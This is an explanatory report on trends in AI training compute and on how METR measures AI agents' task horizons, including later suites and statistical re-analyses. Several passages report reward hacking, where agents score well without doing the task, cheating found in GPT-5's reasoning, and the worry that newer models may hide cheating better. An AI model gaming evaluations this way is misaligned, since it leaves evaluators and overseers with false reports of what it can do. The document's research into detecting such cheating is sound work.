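| Ten largest at release | 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest at release, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
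| Ten largest at release, with them | 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The fastest rate, 9.5× a year, comes from a period when language models were catching up with the largest AI systems. They were comparatively small in 2017, and developers could scale them up quickly using existing chips and methods. Growth slowed to about 5× a year once language models became the largest systems themselves, around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. A trend measured from 2017 would therefore count this catch-up as growth at the frontier.

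The AlphaGo systems, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go in 2017, have the opposite effect on the estimated growth rate. The study estimated that they used far more compute than other models of the time. Because these high values come early in the data, they make growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred fit because most of their compute went into simulating games, which was unusual then.

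### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip, for models since 2018 that were among the ten largest when released. It excluded models made by fine-tuning an earlier one.

| Source of growth | Growth factor | 80% range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
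| Length of training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The shares are based on logarithms because the three factors multiply. Their product is 3.6× a year, below the 4.2× a year that Epoch AI measured directly for the same models' training compute. The figures differ because developers don't report all three details for every model. For models with all three, the combined growth is 4.3× a year. Higher utilization may have contributed a further 1.1× a year, but only 22 models have data on it.

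The number of chips is the largest source of growth in every version of the analysis, and it accounts for nearly half of the growth among the five largest models. Longer training runs contribute almost as much, but they cannot keep lengthening at this rate. At 1.53× a year, run length would grow from 78 days to more than a year in four years, and the chips and methods would be out of date by the time such a run finished. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 4.2× to 2.7× a year.

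Training costs have also grown quickly, by 3.5× a year according to Epoch AI, because only faster chips can raise compute without a matching rise in cost. Compute has grown faster than cost, at 5× a year, which implies that each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute every year. That is close to the 1.49× a year Epoch AI separately estimates for AI chips since 2023. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

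An earlier study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), found slower growth of 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. The two figures cover different periods and may be based on different ways of counting costs. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies the cost by 80 and the faster one by 525.

### Training compute and computing capacity

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, while computing capacity is the rate at which all the chips in a company or the world can perform operations. Analysts usually express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

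AI chip capacity is growing more slowly than training compute. In October 2026 Juniewicz and You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy NVIDIA's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. These figures cover only new chips, while the total in use also depends on past sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running.

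Training compute can grow faster than chip capacity for a while because developers can train for longer and use a larger share of their chips for one run. The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is growth of about 4× a year. A rougher estimate for 2025, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill and likely rental prices, gives a similar result. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so their share can keep rising for a few more years but not indefinitely.

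### Compute outside the final training run

The classic measure of training compute covers only the run that produces the finished model, not experiments, failed attempts or the computing needed to answer users' requests. At 40% utilization, OpenAI could have repeated all of Grok 4's training in about nine days with the capacity it had at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI were training models several times larger, most of its chips would be free for other work during most of the year. A developer could therefore double its research computing without changing the training compute of its next model.

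Reinforcement learning makes even the final run harder to measure. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes only the forward pass, which uses about two operations per parameter per token, so the formula of six does not apply. Developers may also throw away many attempts for each one they learn from. Slow memory access tends to slow chips when they generate text, so typical utilization figures may be too high.

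Reinforcement learning added little to total training compute in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that DeepSeek-R1, which the company built from V3 using reinforcement learning, brought the total to 4.0 × 10^24, about 18% more. Developers have since relied on the technique more heavily, but Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Its summary of its findings, dated July 2026 or later, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If compute had continued to grow 5× a year, a model released in December 2026 would have used about ten times as much as Grok 4. Nobody outside the companies can confirm whether one did, so the evidence for 5× growth is much better up to 2025 than after it.

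Capability may also have become less closely tied to training compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. On this index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models use reinforcement learning and work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. The measured growth of training compute did not speed up by a comparable amount.

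Definitions of training compute differ in what they include. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from the main total. The EU's guidelines include it, along with the compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land. The same model can therefore have two correct totals, and the gap between them grows as developers train on a larger share of model-generated text.

### OpenAI's 2018 estimate

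The best-known early estimate of the trend comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is more than 11× a year, much faster than 5×. AI Impacts quotes the original wording, which gave 3.5 months. OpenAI used the same two methods that researchers use now and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model at the start of the trend, the two methods gave results 7% apart.

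OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would end soon, though it expected cost to limit growth eventually. Growth was already slowing. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in the analysis, gives about 9 × 10^25 FLOP for May 2020. GPT-3, released that month, used less than 1% as much. By July 2025, the extended trend was about 50,000 times higher than Grok 4's training compute.

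Cost alone would have made the trend hard to sustain. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth less than $10 million. If that hardware cost $5 million and each dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing power every year, growing compute tenfold a year would have required more than $60 billion of hardware for a single run by 2023. Epoch AI's study tentatively suggests another explanation. Before 2018, most experiments were small compared with the chips available, so researchers could quickly scale up by using more chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large, purpose-built clusters, which take longer to assemble.

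The choice of data also made the early trend look faster. OpenAI's chart had only 15 models, chosen partly because they used a lot of compute for their time, and AlphaGo Zero was near the end of it. OpenAI's figures imply that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. Epoch AI's current list gives 6.5 × 10^20, less than 1/200 as much, apparently because it counts only the updates to the model and not the simulated games it learned from. With that figure, growth between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero falls to a doubling every 5.8 months, or about 4.2× a year. This calculation uses only two points, so it cannot replace OpenAI's fit, but it shows how much one decision about what to count could change the result.

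The slower rate has been more accurate since. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3 predicts 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. However, Epoch AI chose that rate with GPT-4 already in its data. Using only models released before mid-2020, it found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the largest ones. Those rates predict 0.8 × 10^25 and 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The estimate falls between them, but a forecaster using both rates in 2020 would have had an almost ninefold range for a date less than three years away.

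## How task horizons are measured against human working time

METR's task horizon measures what a finished model can do, rather than the compute used to train it. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in a 2025 paper. METR has kept the main steps but has changed the tasks twice, each time because models had become too capable for the existing ones.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds. It needed them because models from before 2023 could do almost nothing longer.

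One 3-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, a small program of typed commands. A 9-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An 8-hour task is to rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs on graphics chips, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up.

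METR then paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. These professionals generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asked them to work as quickly as they could. The paper uses 807 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

A task's length is the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long rather than two and a half. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no human time to use, so its researchers estimated one.

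Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the average completion time excludes the failed attempts. If the people who gave up would have been the slowest to finish, that average is too short.

METR thinks the larger error is that its measured times are too long for most professionals, who already know the project they are working on. Its contractors started each task without that knowledge. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

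### Fitting the curve

An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task, and METR now uses six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so if a task has a range of possible scores, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours.

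Some agents score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of this, by hand and with software, and several people review suspicious runs before the scores become final.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

p = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, p is the predicted chance of success, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of h and β are the ones that best fit the agent's record. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

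Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of five tasks. These results are invented:

| Human time | Successes out of 8 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 8 | 100% | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 75% | 83% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 32 hours | 0 | 0% | 4% |

In the best fit, h is 2 hours and β is 0.79, with task times in base-2 logarithms. At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39/0.79, or 1.75, doublings shorter than h. This gives a horizon of 36 minutes. None of the five tasks takes 36 minutes, but the horizon is a point on the curve, which is fitted to all the results.

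Because many tasks are variations on one another, METR's actual analysis weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks. To get confidence intervals, METR randomly samples task families, then tasks within each family and runs within each task, and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. The 95% interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite.

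### Reading a horizon

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum post relaying METR's results (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points determine the curve relating task length to success rate, which gives GPT-5 a 39% chance on a 4-hour task and a 26% chance on an 8-hour one. An agent can therefore complete a fair number of tasks much longer than its horizon and fail at many that are much shorter.

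Users who want reliable work will care more about the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 days for 50% horizons.

Higher thresholds would be even more useful, but METR does not report them. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds. METR would need many very short tasks to measure that properly, and a few broken ones would make the result unreliable. If 2% of the tasks had faulty scoring, no agent could legitimately reach 99%.

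An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even when it averages 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if the agent had an even chance on every task, because a second attempt would also fail on many of the failed tasks.

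The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually faster than people, mainly because they take fewer steps. They can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

Running an agent for 30 hours does not demonstrate a 30-hour horizon, because the agent may have spent the time on many small jobs or repeated the same steps without progress. For example, METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

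### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

The doubling time of about seven months comes from the original suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0. Kwa and colleagues tested 12 models that were at the frontier when released, from 2019 to early 2025, and four that were close to it. The models also failed in different ways as they improved. Of 31 sampled failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 happened because the model kept repeating an action that did not work. This caused only two of 32 sampled failures by o1, a later OpenAI model, but o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1's failures came from harder tasks.

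In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of 8 hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but only five of these had a measured human time, down from six. METR estimated the times for the rest.

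METR also switched to different software for running the tests. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, and METR attributes most of the change between versions to the new tasks and to chance.

The doubling time depends on the suite and, much more, on the year in which the fit begins:

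| Models included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth factor (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The brackets show 95% intervals. The 1.0 figure of 196 days is slightly below the paper's 207 because it includes models released later in 2025.

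The two suites give exactly the same growth rate over the whole period, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so both fits use the same old estimates for those three models. These are the earliest models in the fits, so they strongly influence the slope.

From 2023 onward the new suite gives a doubling time about a fifth shorter, because it lowered the older models and raised the newer ones:

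| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's on METR's old task suite and 91 times as long on the new one, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it regards as a natural result of updating the suite without a strict rule for choosing tasks. A growth rate from METR's chart therefore depends partly on which tasks METR selected, and a forecaster should not expect it to be accurate to within 20%.

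The level of any single horizon is even less certain. METR's published estimates for o3 include 110 minutes in the paper, 92 minutes when GPT-5 came out, and 94 and 121 minutes in the table.

The choice of start date affects the estimated growth rate more than the choice of task suite does. The rate since 2024 is based on about two years of data and few models, and METR gave no interval for it. It could reflect a real change of pace, perhaps from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, or a run of unusually strong releases. The fit since 2023 is a compromise that uses more models than the fit since 2024, and its interval excludes both of the other rates.

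### The 16-hour ceiling

METR can locate an agent's horizon only if the agent fails often enough to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. According to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. Once an agent succeeds at nearly all of those, the result depends on a few long tasks.

In the invented example, three more successes on a single task can more than double the fitted horizon. Suppose a stronger agent succeeds in all eight runs on each of the first three tasks, in six of eight on the 8-hour task and in two of eight on the 32-hour task. Its fitted horizon is about 17 hours. If it succeeds in five of eight runs on the 32-hour task instead, the horizon is about 41 hours. If the agent succeeded in every run on every task, the curve would never come down and the data would put no upper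 limit on the horizon.

METR's suite has far more than five tasks, but the same thing happened more gradually. In Time Horizon 1.1, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours, so the upper end was four times the lower. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, it was twelve times the lower. In the Planned Obsolescence post, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the suite was nearly saturated and that it was very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in that range.

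On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart at 16 hours or more. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Above that level, the chart can still show that a new model is very capable, but differences between such models mean little. A doubling time fitted to them would mostly reflect chance results from a few runs on a few tasks, for which METR had largely estimated human completion times rather than measured them.

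The ceiling also makes gaps in the record a bigger problem. METR does not measure every important model, and its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon estimate. A complete test takes at least one to two weeks, even when the tasks are suitable.

### The long tasks of November 2026

METR responded with a new task suite, TH2. Kinniment and colleagues published its results on November 20, 2026. The suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier suites, as well as more open-ended tasks.

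*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the task horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information. This doubling rate is faster than Time Horizon 1.1's estimate for the period since 2023 but slower than its estimate for the period since 2024.

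The two figures fit the earlier record reasonably well. If the horizon started at 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours in mid-August. The check is rough because the 12-hour figure comes from a different suite and has a very wide interval, but growth on the longer tasks has evidently not stalled.

Some press accounts understate how much the growth in task horizons has sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. The original figure was seven months, and four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

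The weak point of the new suite is its human times. Faisal reports that most of them are estimates, probably because measuring them costs too much. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at a task that takes a month, or 167 working hours. If half of all attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in 2025, and failures took as long as successes, that one task would need about 1,000 hours of skilled work, compared with 2,529 hours for the whole 2025 paper.

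Estimated times are a particular problem for the growth rate because they are concentrated among the long tasks, which determine the horizons of the newest models. Suppose horizons rise from 2 hours to 40 hours in 16 months, which means they double every 3.7 months and grow 9.5× a year. If the estimates for the long tasks are twice the time people would really need, the final horizon is actually 20 hours, the doubling time is 4.8 months, and growth is 5.6× a year. If the estimates are too low, growth has been faster than it looks. Even a doubling time of 4.8 months would be much faster than the original trend of doubling every seven months, so an error of that size would change the exact figure of 3.6 months but not the finding that horizons have been growing faster than they did before 2023.

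### Tasks that need judgment

A program could check the answer to every task in the earlier suites. This made it practical to score thousands of runs, but it also weighted the suites toward the kind of work at which AI has improved fastest. Developers train models in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which relies on similar automatic checks. Reinforcement learning is much harder to use for work where success is vague or slow to appear, such as choosing a new research direction.

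METR therefore added a few tasks that require judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

The models are getting better at evaluation design. Newsroom America reports that METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful. The most likely explanation is that METR set the bar below the standard it would need for its own work.

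These results cannot be put on the horizon chart. Fitting a curve takes many tasks of different lengths, each with a clear pass or fail and several runs. Here METR has only a handful of tasks, which its own staff must read and grade. A move from clearly below a bar to just above it shows improvement, but it doesn't give a doubling time and cannot be used to calculate when the designs will become useful. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. "Hard-to-verify or judgment-laden tasks are much harder to study," Putz told MIT Technology Review, as quoted by Faisal.

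Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the shortfall. The same week, OpenAI reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its employees give to its models. The doubling time of 3.6 months is good evidence about long tasks with checkable answers. For research that depends on judgment, METR has found real improvement within a year, starting from models that were of little use, but it has no growth rate to extrapolate.

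## Re-analyses and validity checks of the task-horizon data

METR publishes the results of its test runs, so other researchers can redo the calculation with different assumptions. Several did so in 2026, and METR's own staff tested the method too. These researchers mostly agree about how fast horizons have grown, but they agree less about how long any one model's horizon is or what a longer horizon means.

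### Splines and item-response theory

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human divides an agent's odds of success by the same factor, whether the task goes from 1 minute to 2 or from 8 hours to 16. In October 2026, William Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models.

Their first refit uses a spline, a smooth curve built from short pieces, which can be steep in some places and flat in others. For a model with ability α,

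log odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

where t is the task's human time, β is a constant that all the models share, and f is the spline. If f were a straight line, this would be close to METR's own formula. The only restriction on the shape of f is that it can never fall, so a longer task cannot count as easier on average.

The second refit adds item-response theory, a method for scoring exams that uses students' right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each task gets its own difficulty, based on how all the models did on it, and a spline relates difficulty to human time. Two tasks that take humans 10 minutes can therefore differ in difficulty, whereas METR's curve predicts the same success rate for both.

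This refit also accounts for the similarity between a model's repeated runs on the same task. If those runs were independent, a model would be expected to succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but in METR's data it does so on 83%. Eight runs on one task are therefore much less informative than one run on each of eight tasks.

In both refits, task difficulty rises with the time humans take, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat, so a tenfold gain in horizon in that range takes less improvement than elsewhere.

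The flat stretch in the middle has limited influence on METR's chart because METR's fit uses a model's results on every task, from seconds to many hours long. After rescaling, Fithian's ability scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. Equal distances on METR's chart therefore represent nearly equal steps in ability, but the times on its axis are unreliable for models in the flat stretch.

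The two statisticians compared the methods by repeatedly fitting each one to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Both refits beat a slightly improved version of METR's curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, all three curves are nearly the same. Neither refit uses release dates, and the statisticians do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

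*BRIDGE* (2026) also applied item-response theory to METR's data, but related difficulty to human time with a straight line, which accounts for 81% of the variation. That fit is compatible with a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, since this range covers only about four of the 17 doublings between 1 second and 30 hours. Fithian warns that another flat or steep stretch could appear for tasks longer than a day, and that checks based on a straight line would not detect it.

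### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact. In a November 2026 check, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time was stable, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, assuming a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people.

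The growth rate is stable because a constant error cancels out of it. If every human time, and so every horizon h, is too long by a factor c, then

log(c × h) = log c + log h

and every point on the logarithmic chart rises by the same amount, log c.

The slope changes if METR had stronger people attempting the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. Suppose the times for 1-minute tasks are right, but the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as typical professionals, who would have needed 32 hours. Going from the 1-minute tasks to these tasks would then take 10.9 doublings rather than 9.9, so a measured doubling time of 7 months would really be 6.4 months.

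Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, made a similar argument in a January 2026 METR note on limitations. The tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length should have little effect on the long-run doubling time. Kwa also defended leaving out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty.

Random errors in task times can also bias the horizon estimates. In a March 2026 note for METR on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry found that 80% of single human attempts fall within about 3× of a task's true time, and 80% of researchers' estimates within 4×. The tasks with the longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, just as the top scorers on a test are more likely than others to have been lucky. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

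To estimate the effect, Barry added increasing amounts of artificial noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.6. Barry considers the size of the correction very uncertain and cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 barely changed, so noise in the human times may have made recent growth look faster than it was.

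Comparisons with human performance are much more sensitive to the quality of the human data. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines a horizon as the longest task on which a model succeeds more often than METR's contractors did. The contractors also succeed less often as tasks get longer, with an estimated success rate of 22% on the longest ones. By this definition, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The horizon drops to 36 minutes under the assumption that better-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks. The post does not take the larger figure literally and argues that METR needs better human baselines. METR's own horizons avoid this problem because they use a fixed success rate, but a claim that agents have reached human level on long tasks would depend heavily on how hard the contractors tried.

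### Thin data on long tasks

The original suite had only 14 tasks of between 1 and 4 hours, the range in which frontier models advanced during 2025. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) shows how much a model's measured horizon could depend on a few of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of runs at tasks of 1 to 2 hours and on none at tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and METR's curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic was avoiding training in that area for safety reasons. Since the task descriptions are public, a developer could also raise its model's horizon, intentionally or not, by training on similar contests.

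Kwa acknowledged the shortage in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), explaining that METR made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are very expensive to create. Longer tasks cost even more. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt it. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours.

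Barry's note for METR tried several other changes on the same model:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Same slope for all models | about 8.4 hours |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5.3 hours |

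In the second row, giving the model a better record oddly shortens its horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope much shallower. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve, so the shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Part of the 12-hour estimate therefore comes from the shape of the curve rather than the model's success on long tasks.

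Leaving out the public tasks addresses a different concern, that the model might have trained on them. Most of the resulting drop comes from a few RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. All the alternatives in the table are within METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is at its lower edge.

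Researchers disagree more about 80% horizons. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates them about tenfold, because hard tasks of a given length lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. Barry's results suggest that Moss's estimate is too pessimistic. A local average of Opus 4.6's success rates, which assumes no particular curve, gives an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, almost the same as METR's method. Several other curves give longer horizons. Even if Moss is right, forecasts would shift by an estimated one year at most, according to the post, because the error affects all models similarly.

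*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that the logistic curve itself may produce the exponential trend. In the comments, a METR employee replaced the curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth, though with much larger error bars. Another commenter got a similar trend from local averages. The METR employee attributed this to the tasks being spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of human time, while the models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, for instance, the raw score rose from 66% to 75% and the horizon roughly tripled. On a chart of raw scores, the same progress would look modest. The growth is therefore exponential when difficulty is measured in human time, but a tripled horizon does not make a model three times as useful.

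### Clean tasks and automatic scoring

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic enough that even the 80% horizons are easy to overinterpret. Lee expects the problem to grow with task length, because goals often change during weeks-long projects.

In a note for METR, Kwa accepts much of this criticism and adds that automatic scoring creates another bias, because developers train heavily on tasks that can be scored automatically. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those developers train on, which is hard. There is also some evidence that the time a task takes humans does not predict its difficulty for models in every kind of software work. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, but when OpenAI tested models on paid freelance jobs, price did not correlate with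 the models' success rate, and Kwa did not know why.

Code that passes automatic tests may still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers because it is poorly documented, ignores the project's conventions or makes later changes harder. Under holistic scoring, a person judges the whole piece of work and would count such code as a failure. Suppose maintainers would accept 70% of the solutions that pass. GPT-5 would then need to pass the tests 71% of the time to have half its work accepted. Its published 50% and 80% horizons imply a curve on which it passes that often only for tasks of up to about 45 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If maintainers accepted less than half of the passing solutions, GPT-5 could not have half its work accepted at any task length.

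If maintainers accepted a constant share of solutions, horizons would be shorter but would grow at the same rate, as long as the slope of the curve stayed the same. The horizon for acceptable work would grow more slowly than METR's chart shows if maintainers rejected a larger share of long solutions than of short ones, and faster if newer models also wrote cleaner code.

Reward hacking can also inflate measured horizons. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. METR expects that extending this kind of checking to more capable models will take considerable work. If newer models cheat more often or hide it better, undetected cases would make horizons appear to grow faster than they really do.

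### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025 METR applied its method to benchmarks in other fields. According to Kwa's note for METR, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so computer use would be three to four years behind software if both horizons double every seven months.

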